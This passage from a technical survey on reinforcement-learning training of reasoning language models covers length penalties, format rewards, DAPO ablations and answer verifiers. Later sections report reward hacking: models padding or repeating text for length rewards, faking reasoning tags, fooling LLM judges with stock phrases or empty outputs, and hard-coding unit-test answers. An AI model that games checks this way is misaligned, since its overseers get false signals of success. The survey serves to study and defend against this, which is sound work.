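$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

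The team allowed 20,480 tokens and used an interval of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens is 2,048 past that point, which is half the interval, and its penalty is −0.5. The trainer adds the penalty to the reward for correctness:

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
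| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, whatever their lengths. *L*<sub>max</sub> is easy to misread when copying the settings, because *DAPO* also calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length". Using that number as *L*<sub>max</sub> would start the penalty at 12,288 tokens.

GRPO's normalisation changes how strongly this penalty acts. In a group of eight right and eight wrong answers, where one right answer has 18,432 tokens and the rest are short, the long right answer gets an advantage of +0.54 and the other right ones get +1.06. Training still reinforces the long answer, but about half as strongly. If all 16 answers are right and one has 18,432 tokens, that one gets −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26. A penalty of 0.05 would produce the same advantages in this all-right group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A right answer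 slightly over the threshold therefore gets the same advantage as a single wrong answer among 16 would. The final DAPO recipe avoids this because dynamic sampling discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, but the team added dynamic sampling after the penalty.

It is also unclear whether the filter stayed on after the penalty was added. If it did, the penalty could directly affect only answers that finished in the last 4,096 tokens, because truncated answers did not contribute to the loss.

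### The DAPO ablation ladder

The DAPO team started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added one change at a time, measuring each version on AIME 2024:

| Version | Score (%) | Gain | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 | Truncation |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | +2 | Entropy collapse |
| + Soft overlong penalty | 41 | +3 | Truncation |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | +1 | Length weighting |
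| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | Questions that give no update |

The two truncation changes add nine of the 20 points. Without the eight points from dynamic sampling, the recipe would have stayed below DeepSeek's 47%.

Each gain was measured with the earlier changes already in place. If the team had added the soft penalty before the filter, the penalty might have produced most of the six points credited to the filter. The five changes together added 20 points in this run, but these results can't be used to rank them.

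Some of the gains are also small compared with the noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a problem that goes from never solved to always solved raises the score by 3.3 points. The team averaged 32 runs of the test, or 960 answers per score, which keeps the random sampling error below about 1.6 points, but the gain from the token-level loss is only one point.

*DAPO* gives a single score for each version, and repeating the training would add further variation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes, mostly on an 8B model. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy at which it would level off. When they trained the same recipe three times, these estimates varied by up to 1.5 points either way, even though they tested on 1,000 problems.

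### Independent tests of the DAPO recipe

Lian's much smaller-scale experiments call into question the ladder's largest step, dynamic sampling. He trained a 1.5B model on Countdown and got his best overall results from DAPO without dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling also added more than 25% to the time per step. He argues that it can discard the right answers to a question and leave only inferior ones to learn from. But DAPO's rule discards whole questions, so either his code works differently or his explanation is wrong. Results from a 1.5B model on a narrow puzzle are also weak evidence about a 32B model on competition mathematics.

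Khatri and colleagues compared several published recipes and found that DAPO's accuracy levelled off below that of their own recipe, ScaleRL. They had changed DAPO's dynamic sampling for efficiency, sampling a larger batch and dropping the questions that give no update instead of replacing them. When they swapped only DAPO's loss into ScaleRL, accuracy levelled off at about the same point as with ScaleRL's own loss, but took longer to get there. How well DAPO's loss performs depends heavily on the other settings. They also describe a separate study in which LitePPO, a simpler recipe, beat both GRPO and DAPO on smaller models and budgets.

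Choi and colleagues trained on six kinds of task with equal computing budgets. Across 17 benchmarks, their method averaged 58.1% on Qwen3-4B and their version of DAPO averaged 56.8%. They had removed DAPO's length penalty and used a more efficient form of dynamic sampling, so the comparison doesn't test DAPO's handling of truncation.

### How long should the limit be?

DeepScaleR and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning both started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, but DeepScaleR raised the token limit in stages during training, while NVIDIA kept it at about 8,000 tokens for most of its run. The projects also used different training tasks and algorithms, so their scores can't show which schedule was better.

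A short token limit makes each training step cheaper, so the policy can learn from more answers on the same budget. A distilled model that starts out verbose may lose little under a short limit, since Mu and colleagues found that training with an 8,192-token cap made such models less dependent on long answers. Raising the limit in stages keeps the early steps cheap and gives the model more room once it uses the space well. A longer limit can't help if answers never end, a problem that arose in the third stage of NVIDIA's run.

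Khatri and colleagues ran a more direct test, using the same recipe and model with limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The longer limit raised the estimated ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, more than their two-point error margin. It also slowed training, so that the run needed about 11,300 GPU-hours to make half of its eventual gain, compared with about 2,500 for the run with the shorter limit. Their fitted curves imply that after 16,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit would have made 97% of its eventual gain and the other 66%.

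The best token limit therefore depends on how long a project trains. In a short training run, the lower limit would produce a better model, and a team could wrongly conclude that longer answers don't help. R1-Zero improved when DeepSeek doubled its limit late in training, which fits the same pattern.

### Truncation rates as a warning sign

Khatri and colleagues found that, at a batch size of 768 answers, training usually became unstable when 10–15% of answers were truncated at the token limit. Performance then fell and did not recover without intervention. Their early baseline failed after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as truncation passed 10%, and their copy of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe failed after about 6,000. In ScaleRL runs on the same 8B model, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With a larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, it stayed below 2% throughout.

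Khatri and colleagues attribute the damage to a smaller effective batch, since truncated answers don't count towards it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because losing 15% of 768 answers is a modest reduction that still leaves about 650. Changes unrelated to length also delayed the failure. Runs stayed stable to about 5,000 GPU-hours with a wider clip range, about 6,000 with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and about 7,000 with a different loss function. Truncation may be partly a symptom of a policy that is already deteriorating and writing longer and longer answers. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the truncation rate, which is easy to do.

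### Interruptions and recipes without a length penalty

ScaleRL interrupts long answers instead of penalizing length. If an answer is still going at a randomly chosen point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the trainer inserts a sentence saying that time is up, then the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has up to 2,048 tokens to write its final answer. This lets the verifier score an attempt that would otherwise have been cut off, so a model that has nearly solved the problem may still get credit. The random cutoff is meant to prepare the model for different limits.

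Khatri and colleagues also trained a version for 16,000 GPU-hours that replaced the interruptions with DAPO's penalty, applied only to right answers. It did no better, and the two versions' estimated ceilings were within two points of each other. The choice of method therefore seems to matter little in a recipe that is already stable.

Choi and colleagues also removed the penalty, but for simplicity, leaving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B's answers still became shorter, so the penalty may be unnecessary for a model whose answers start out close to the token limit.

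Song and Zheng trained their model for accuracy first, then for shorter answers. The first stage keeps clip-higher and dynamic sampling but has no length term. The second stage rewards shorter answers only on questions where every answer in the group is right, so the model is never pushed to shorten its work on problems it still gets wrong. Their 7B model scored 42.8% on AIME 2024 after the first stage and 43.3% after the second, so shortening the answers did not reduce its accuracy.

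## How did models game the format and length rewards that authors added?

Besides rewarding right answers, projects add length penalties and, more commonly, format rewards. A format reward gives the model credit for putting its reasoning and its answer inside separate pairs of tags, or for putting the final answer in a box written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. This helps the verifier find the answer so it can check it. Some teams also use format rewards to get the model to write out its reasoning. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) gives this reason for the format reward it borrowed to train Qwen2.5 models on logic puzzles. Length rewards are meant to keep responses within the token limit, or to make the model work longer on problems it can't yet solve.

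Format and length rewards are much easier to earn than the reward for a right answer. On questions the model never solves, they are the only part of the reward that can produce an update in GRPO.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the accuracy reward for response *i*, and let *f<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. With a format bonus of size *λ*, the total reward is *c<sub>i</sub>* + *λf<sub>i</sub>*. If every response in the group is wrong, all the *c<sub>i</sub>* are 0. Writing *q* for the share of responses in the right format, GRPO's advantage becomes

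$$A_i=\frac{\lambda f_i-\lambda q}{\lambda\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\frac{f_i-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out when rewards are normalized within a group. If two of four wrong answers earn a 0.1 format bonus, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A group with two right and two wrong answers would produce the same advantages under an accuracy reward alone, so training reinforces the tags as strongly as it would reinforce a correct solution.

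Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, a tenth of what the group with two right answers would get. Dr. GRPO drops this division because of the difficulty bias, so a small bonus has little effect on its advantages. This doesn't limit the effect of a large bonus such as DeepSeek's format reward, which had the same weight as accuracy.

Suppose instead that one response in the group is right and formatted, one is wrong but formatted, and two are wrong and unformatted. Their rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their GRPO advantages are +1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. GRPO then makes the formatted wrong answer less likely, though by a little less than the two unformatted ones.

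The bonus therefore matters most for weak models and hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, about 81% of its groups of four answers contain only wrong ones. At a 20% solve rate, about 41% do.

A format bonus also stops having an effect once the model has learned the format. If all four sampled answers to a question are wrong but use the tags, each earns 0.1, so their advantages are zero and the question produces no update. The format reward can therefore stay at its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. A length term can affect training for longer, because sampled responses nearly always differ in length and can still receive different rewards.

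Average reward is a poor guide to progress in these conditions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about one author's runs on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma doesn't name the reward term responsible in the preface, where this figure appears, so the case illustrates the symptom but not a specific exploit. When this happens, Verma advises examining each component of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour.

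His remedy for a hacked reward with several terms is to make it depend on correctness. If only right answers receive the format bonus, the group of four wrong answers gets four zeros and produces no update. This removes the exploit, but also the signal on unsolved questions that made the bonus attractive. When a question's first few samples all fail, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead draws more samples, 20 in its example, at a higher temperature and trains only on the correct ones. It discards over 95% of these extra samples, so the cleaner signal requires a lot of computation.

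### Format shortcuts in Logic-RL

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of format exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each character in these puzzles either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which characters lie. The researchers prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its conclusion inside another, and a program checked the tags by matching patterns in the text.

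Under early versions of the rules, the team repeatedly saw seven kinds of behaviour that it classed as reward hacking, and it tightened the rules in response. The table pairs each behaviour with the rule that would catch it.

| Behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|
| Skipping the thinking section and answering directly | Each tag must appear exactly once, in order |
| Going back to thinking after giving an answer | Each tag must appear exactly once, in order |
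| Guessing repeatedly without reasoning | The thinking section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Repeating the question, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here" | The thinking section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Putting the reasoning inside the answer tags | The conclusion must be easy to extract and read |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The conclusion must be easy to extract and read |
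| Arranging a right answer so that the program couldn't extract it | The conclusion must be easy to extract and read |

The last behaviour isn't an exploit, since a model gains nothing from a right answer that the program can't read. The placeholder phrase probably came from the prompt, which showed the words "reasoning process here" between the tags. A model that copied this example would satisfy a rule that checked only for text between tags.

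In the final version, a correct format scored +1 and an incorrect one −1. A fully right answer added +2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2. The total was therefore +3 for a right answer in the right format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −3 for a malformed response with no readable answer. A wrong answer in the right format scored 2.5 points above the worst outcome and 3.5 below the best. Format still had a large effect on the score, but only a right answer could bring the total above zero.

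Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable". The rule requiring genuine reasoning is the hardest to enforce, and their description doesn't explain how a pattern-matching program could recognise such reasoning. The tag rules are much easier to trust because a program can count tags and check their order.

The team says the exploits occurred under its "early imperfect rule design" but doesn't give a training step. Its main run lasted 3,600 steps and raised average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters from 19% to 89%, so a strict format reward needn't stop a model from learning the task. It's unclear how much the stricter rules contributed because the team didn't report a matching run under the early rules. The team also used a modified REINFORCE++, a different policy-gradient method from GRPO, so the calculation for GRPO's groups doesn't apply exactly.

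Strict formatting also limited the choice of model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write blocks of Python code that conflicted with the required layout, and neither removing the system prompt nor penalizing certain markup fully fixed this. The team suggested that looser formatting might work better.

### Format penalties on base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed final answer. The second reward can score a wrong answer above a right one, because a wrong answer in a box earns 0 and a right answer without a box earns −1.

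Suppose four of the eight responses to a question are right but unboxed, and the other four are wrong but boxed. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every right answer gets an advantage of −1 and every wrong answer gets +1. The update makes the reasoning behind the right answers less likely. Early in training, base models often ignore formatting instructions, so groups like this can be common when reinforcing correct reasoning matters most.

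Under the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew rapidly early in training without any gain in accuracy, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues plot these changes over training but describe their timing only as early and late.

GRPO's length bias can't explain why Llama's responses grew longer, because the code divided the loss by the group's total token count, as DAPO does. The format penalty may not be the whole cause. Mistral-7B's responses grew in the same way without a format penalty when the team trained it on the hardest of three problem sets, where it rarely got a right answer. The format penalty probably had a similar effect on Llama by turning many of its right answers into failures.

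The team fixed this by dropping the format term. Responses earned 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the weaker models got a simpler prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking without asking for a boxed answer. In early trials, the more complex prompt had made these models produce a lot of irrelevant text. With the simpler recipe, Llama-3.1-8B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. The team also matched the difficulty of the training problems to each model, which accounts for an unknown part of these gains.

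The results are hard to reconcile with *Logic-RL*, where a strict format reward worked on a closely related 7B model. One difference is that Xie and colleagues recommended ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, which they found made the format much easier for a base model to follow. A format rule is less likely to penalize good reasoning if the model can easily follow it. But this doesn't explain the late decline of Qwen2.5-7B, which could already follow the format. The two projects used different tasks, algorithms and formats, and neither tested the other's reward.

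Removing the format reward also makes it harder for the verifier to find answers in the less structured output, unless a good prompt teaches the model the format, as it did for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

### Repetition under a length reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, added a length reward to control response length. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning from a stronger model, then trained them on MATH with PPO and a reward of 1 for a right answer. Both models' responses grew past the 16K-token window, and training accuracy fell to near zero. They used OpenRLHF, one of the libraries in which Liu and colleagues found that the loss was divided by response length, so the loss may have contributed to the growth.

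Their replacement, the Cosine Reward, depends on both correctness and length. For a response of length *L*,

$$R(L)=r_L+\tfrac{1}{2}(r_0-r_L)\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\Big)$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the reward at length zero and *r<sub>L</sub>* is the reward at the maximum length. Right and wrong answers have separate values of both. (The appendix prints the two end points in the opposite order, so anyone copying the formula should check that short right answers score highest.) A separate penalty applies to responses that reach the limit.

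In one of the tested settings, the reward for a right answer falls from 6 to 5 as the response lengthens, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0:

| Share of the maximum length | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 5.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 5.15 | −1.46 |

The reward was meant to make the model stop early when it had the answer and think longer when it didn't. But it counts tokens, so padding has the same effect as thinking of the same length. Lengthening a wrong answer raises the reward ten times as much as lengthening a right answer lowers it. Padding therefore raises the expected reward of a model that can't improve its chance of being right, as long as that chance is below 10/11, or about 91%.

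The Cosine Reward made length and training accuracy steadier and improved test results. With enough further training, however, the Llama model began repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions. The word "alternatively", which the team used as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The team doesn't report the training step at which the repetition began. This is a clear reward exploit, because the formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward.

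Yeo and colleagues found that the reward pushed length up harder when training accuracy was low, which led to more repetition and called for a stronger penalty. Responses also got longer when the team lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones. They interpreted this as learned risk aversion, in which the model has to be more confident before stopping to answer is worthwhile. When they reversed the slope of the reward for right answers, so that longer ones earned more, length increased explosively.

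Their fix was a penalty on repeated phrases. A program scans the response for repeated runs of *N* consecutive tokens and penalizes each token in the later copy only. Penalizing individual tokens worked better than giving the whole response one lower score, presumably because the model could learn exactly where it went wrong.

The repetition penalty also worked better with its own discount factor, a number that reduces the credit a token gets for later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before a reward gets 0.7% of the credit, while with 0.999 it gets 61%. The best MATH-500 score, 58.0%, came from a factor of 1 for correctness and 0.999 for repetition. Using 1 for both gave 55.7%. Lowering both to 0.99 gave 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning, because early steps in a solution got almost no credit for the right answer at the end.

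The penalty made responses shorter and improved test performance. It could punish legitimate repetition, such as copying an equation from one line to the next, and would probably miss padding that uses different words each time, but the team didn't test for either problem. The penalty is also hard to use with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. A GRPO project would have to lower the score of the whole response instead, which worked less well here.

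### Longer answers without longer thinking

Longer responses can also earn more reward when nobody has written a length reward. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on a mixture of tasks. They are a different group from the Zeng and Huang who led *SimpleRL-Zoo*. A verifier scored the mathematics and science questions. A learned reward model scored open-ended requests, such as writing and casual conversation, from −5 to 5 because they have no answer to check.

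During training, the answer sections of the open-ended responses kept getting longer, while the thinking sections did not. The team attributes this to the known tendency of learned reward models to favour longer responses. The format reward didn't prevent it because it rewarded a thinking section of any length. The runs lasted up to about 700 steps, and the team doesn't say at which step the pattern started.

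The Tencent team added two length penalties on the open-ended tasks. The first applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking, and it grows steadily until it reaches −1 at a difference of 2,048 tokens. The second depends only on the answer's length. It is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then −0.00025 for every token in the answer, and −1 above 4,096 tokens. The trainer adds the two penalties and doubles the total.

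An answer of 3,000 tokens after 300 tokens of thinking gets penalties of −1 and −0.75, which total −3.5 after doubling. After 2,500 tokens of thinking, the same answer gets only the second penalty, which doubles to −1.5. A model can therefore gain two points by thinking longer, but filler in the thinking section would gain the same two points because the penalty is based on token count. Shortening the answer to 800 tokens would remove both penalties without any extra thinking.

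The team reports that length grew more steadily with the penalties, and says its ablations support using them. It also raised the token limit gradually from 2,048 to 24,576 during training, which helps prevent sudden jumps in length. Training on mathematics alongside the open-ended tasks mattered too, because open-ended tasks alone rarely produced step-by-step reasoning. The penalties probably removed the incentive for bloated answers, while the verifiable mathematics tasks encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

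### Format learning counted as reasoning gains

Format can distort results even without an exploit during training. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, which began as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. After training, the model improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% in logic puzzles.

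The team took the logic puzzles from 96 of the automatically generated tasks in Reasoning Gym. The prompts told the model to put its answer inside answer tags, but the starting model consistently used a LaTeX box instead and scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. After training, it reached high accuracy on these easy tasks, and the team concluded that formatting is "relatively easy to learn".

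Some of the 54.8% gain therefore probably comes from the model learning to use the required tags. For example, a hypothetical model that could solve 60% of a set of easy puzzles but used the tags in only one response out of ten would score 6% under a strict verifier. If training taught it only to use the tags, its score would rise to 60%, a gain of 54 points without any improvement in reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* doesn't separate the effect of the tags from improvements in reasoning, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gain came from each.

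The trained model often made no meaningful progress on some of the harder puzzles involving games, code and abstract patterns. The team attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. Learning the tags may therefore help only where the model could already find the answer.

Learning to follow an instruction about tags is a useful gain, but a report is misleading if it presents that gain as better reasoning. Liu and colleagues' template experiments on Qwen2.5-Math also show this problem. A project could separate formatting gains from reasoning gains with little extra compute by scoring the starting model a second time with a verifier that accepts an answer in either format.

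## How did models fool answer checkers and unit tests?

Many open projects rewarded only answers that a program could check, partly because they expected such a reward to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek gave this reason for avoiding neural reward models. Cui and colleagues called exact answer matching unhackable in PRIME, an open recipe from 2025, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

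DeepSeek trained R1, unlike R1-Zero, to answer general requests helpfully, and used a learned reward model to score those answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, kept falling. DeepSeek used the learned reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

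As expected, mathematics checkers that compare a final answer with a stored one have mostly been hard to fool, but the models being trained have fooled language models acting as checkers and programs that test only part of what the task requires.

### Random and exploitable mistakes

A verifier makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. False positives lower its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and false negatives lower its recall, the share of right answers it accepts.

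Let *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *ρ*<sup>+</sup> the chance of accepting a wrong answer and *ρ*<sup>−</sup> the chance of rejecting a right one. If the mistakes are random, the average reward that the verifier gives is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r$$

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − *ρ*<sup>+</sup> − *ρ*<sup>−</sup>. As long as this gap is positive, the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

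Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues (2025) on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

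Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

The formula fails when the checker's mistakes depend on something the policy can control. Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any response containing one particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a sound checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this and similar experiments that the policy's ability to find and reproduce a mistake matters more than how often the checker makes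 it.

GRPO helps rare false positives spread, because a wrong answer gets the largest possible advantage when it is the only one in its group that the verifier accepts.

### Right answers that rule-based checkers reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of mathematics checkers. It used 1,000 questions from each of four training sets: MATH and the sets behind DeepScaleR, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1. Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek's distilled models generated 8,000 responses to these questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the stored answer, and its judgments agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000.

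They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the responses from DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. All three had a precision above 99%, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. But their average recall was only 86%, meaning they rejected 14% of correct answers, and it was 78% on the Skywork-OR1 questions. The rules often fail to match equivalent answers written differently, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes.

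The rule-based checkers accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge. A checker that worked well for a project's first model may therefore reject more right answers from a stronger one trained later.

Suppose four responses in a group of eight are right, but the checker rejects two of them because of their notation. The two accepted responses get an advantage of +1.732, and the two rejected ones get −0.577, the same as the four wrong responses. The update reinforces the accepted notation along with the reasoning, and penalizes sound reasoning that ended in the rejected notation. Policies adapt to this pressure. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer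 in Chinese. This isn't a reward exploit, because the policy was rewarded for correct answers.

False negatives, or correct answers that the checker rejects, also lower the final score. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The final score was 51.8% with the faulty rejections and 54.5% after the team fixed them.

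The settings of a checker matter as much as the choice of checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote stored answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of common checkers. One configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and another accepted 95.2%. Xin also found that a rule-based checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or larger. A policy would gain little from this flaw, since it would have to nearly solve the problem first.

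Rejecting correct answers also distorts the test scores that projects report. Huang and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, and got 25.7% with a rule-based checker and 39.0% with GPT-4o as the checker. A project that scores its starting model with strict rules may therefore overstate what training added, as with the format effects in the previous section.

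### Wrong answers that model-based checkers accept

A language model can recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes, so several teams tried using one as the verifier. Huang and colleagues used a hybrid checker that applies rules first and sends the model only the answers that the rules reject.

They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on the DeepScaleR questions and compared several models in the second stage. The precision and recall below are averages over answers the rules had already rejected, which are the hard cases. The last two columns show the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks and whether the policy learned to exploit the checker.

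| Second-stage model | Precision | Recall | Best score | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | | | 55.0% | None seen |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | None seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | Yes |
| General-verifier, another trained 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% | None seen |

The untrained second stage added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The team's fine-tuned version was more accurate in the static test but worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the policy began to earn reward with a single symbol or long, meaningless text. Test accuracy then fell and the run eventually collapsed. The table understates the damage because it lists each run's best checkpoint instead of its last.

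The rule-based first stage does not prevent this. A meaningless response fails the rules, so the hybrid checker passes it to the model, which the policy can fool.

Huang and colleagues detected the exploit by comparing the checkers' rewards with GPT-4o's. At every saved checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o score them. The fine-tuned checker's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, while the other checkers' rewards stayed close.

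They then tested the checkers with 13 kinds of deceptive response to 471 questions. Fine-tuning had made their checker easier to fool with some kinds, such as a prefix asserting that the answer is right, which worked 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Meaningless text fooled the untrained model 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one only 10.6%, yet the policy used such text to exploit only the fine-tuned one. The general-verifier model also failed many of these tests but got through training without visible hacking. A weakness therefore doesn't guarantee an exploit, since the policy must first happen to produce the response that triggers it. Each checker had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

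xVerify's two models, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, were the most robust checkers in this test. None of the six representative kinds of deception fooled either model more than about 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a checker of this type and saw no reward hacking. Checkers that write out reasoning before their verdict were more vulnerable, perhaps because a misleading response can steer that reasoning.

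### Collapse onto stock phrases and empty outputs

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems but kept earning rewards. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a stored answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only stock phrases that would normally introduce a solution, yet the judge kept marking them correct. Gupta and Joshi report that a single such phrase made up 94.26% of the outputs.

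*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar collapse to empty responses, which Gupta and Joshi say occurred in five of ten repeated runs on MATH problems.

GRPO's advantages help explain why a policy stays collapsed. Early on, an accepted empty response in a group of failures gets the maximum advantage, so training quickly makes such responses more common. Once every response in a group is empty and accepted, the question produces no update that could move the policy back towards solving the problem. A loss that divides by length would speed up the collapse, because each token in an accepted 10-token response would get 100 times the weight of one in an accepted 1,000-token response.

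Zhao and colleagues then measured how often judges accept such empty content by submitting ten examples, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, to several judges on five sets of questions. On a general-knowledge set, the average acceptance rate was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 66.2% for Llama-3-70B, 10.4% for GPT-4o, and less than 1% for GPT-o1 and Claude-4. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was only 9.0%, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer.

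Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. The judge may have been working out the answer from the question and then crediting the response with it, though Zhao and colleagues' measurements don't establish the cause.

Zhao and colleagues' main fix was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 questions from a set of 160,000 labelled examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. Judges fine-tuned on the original set plus these new examples accepted almost none of the ten contentless responses, and the 7B version agreed with human graders about as well as before. The ten responses weren't in the training data, so the fix carried over to inputs the judges hadn't seen. But Gupta and Joshi point out that this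 test used fixed inputs, whereas a policy in training can search for new ones.

*AdvJudge-Zero* retrained its judges on inputs that had fooled them, then tested the retrained judges in training. None of the eight collapses previously seen across two datasets recurred. However, a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Hard-coded outputs in code training

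Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A test suite is a weaker rule-based verifier than an answer key because it checks the program on only a few of its possible inputs. A program that recognises those inputs and prints the stored outputs passes without solving the problem.

The Agentica project and the company Together AI, which openly released the 14B coding model DeepCoder in April 2025, reported that on problems with few tests, the model tended to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers. They therefore kept only problems with at least five tests. They also gave no partial credit, because it could reward programs that print the answers to the public tests. A program earned 1 if it passed every test the trainer ran and 0 otherwise. For problems with many tests, the trainer ran the 15 with the longest inputs, which the developers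 took to be the hardest.

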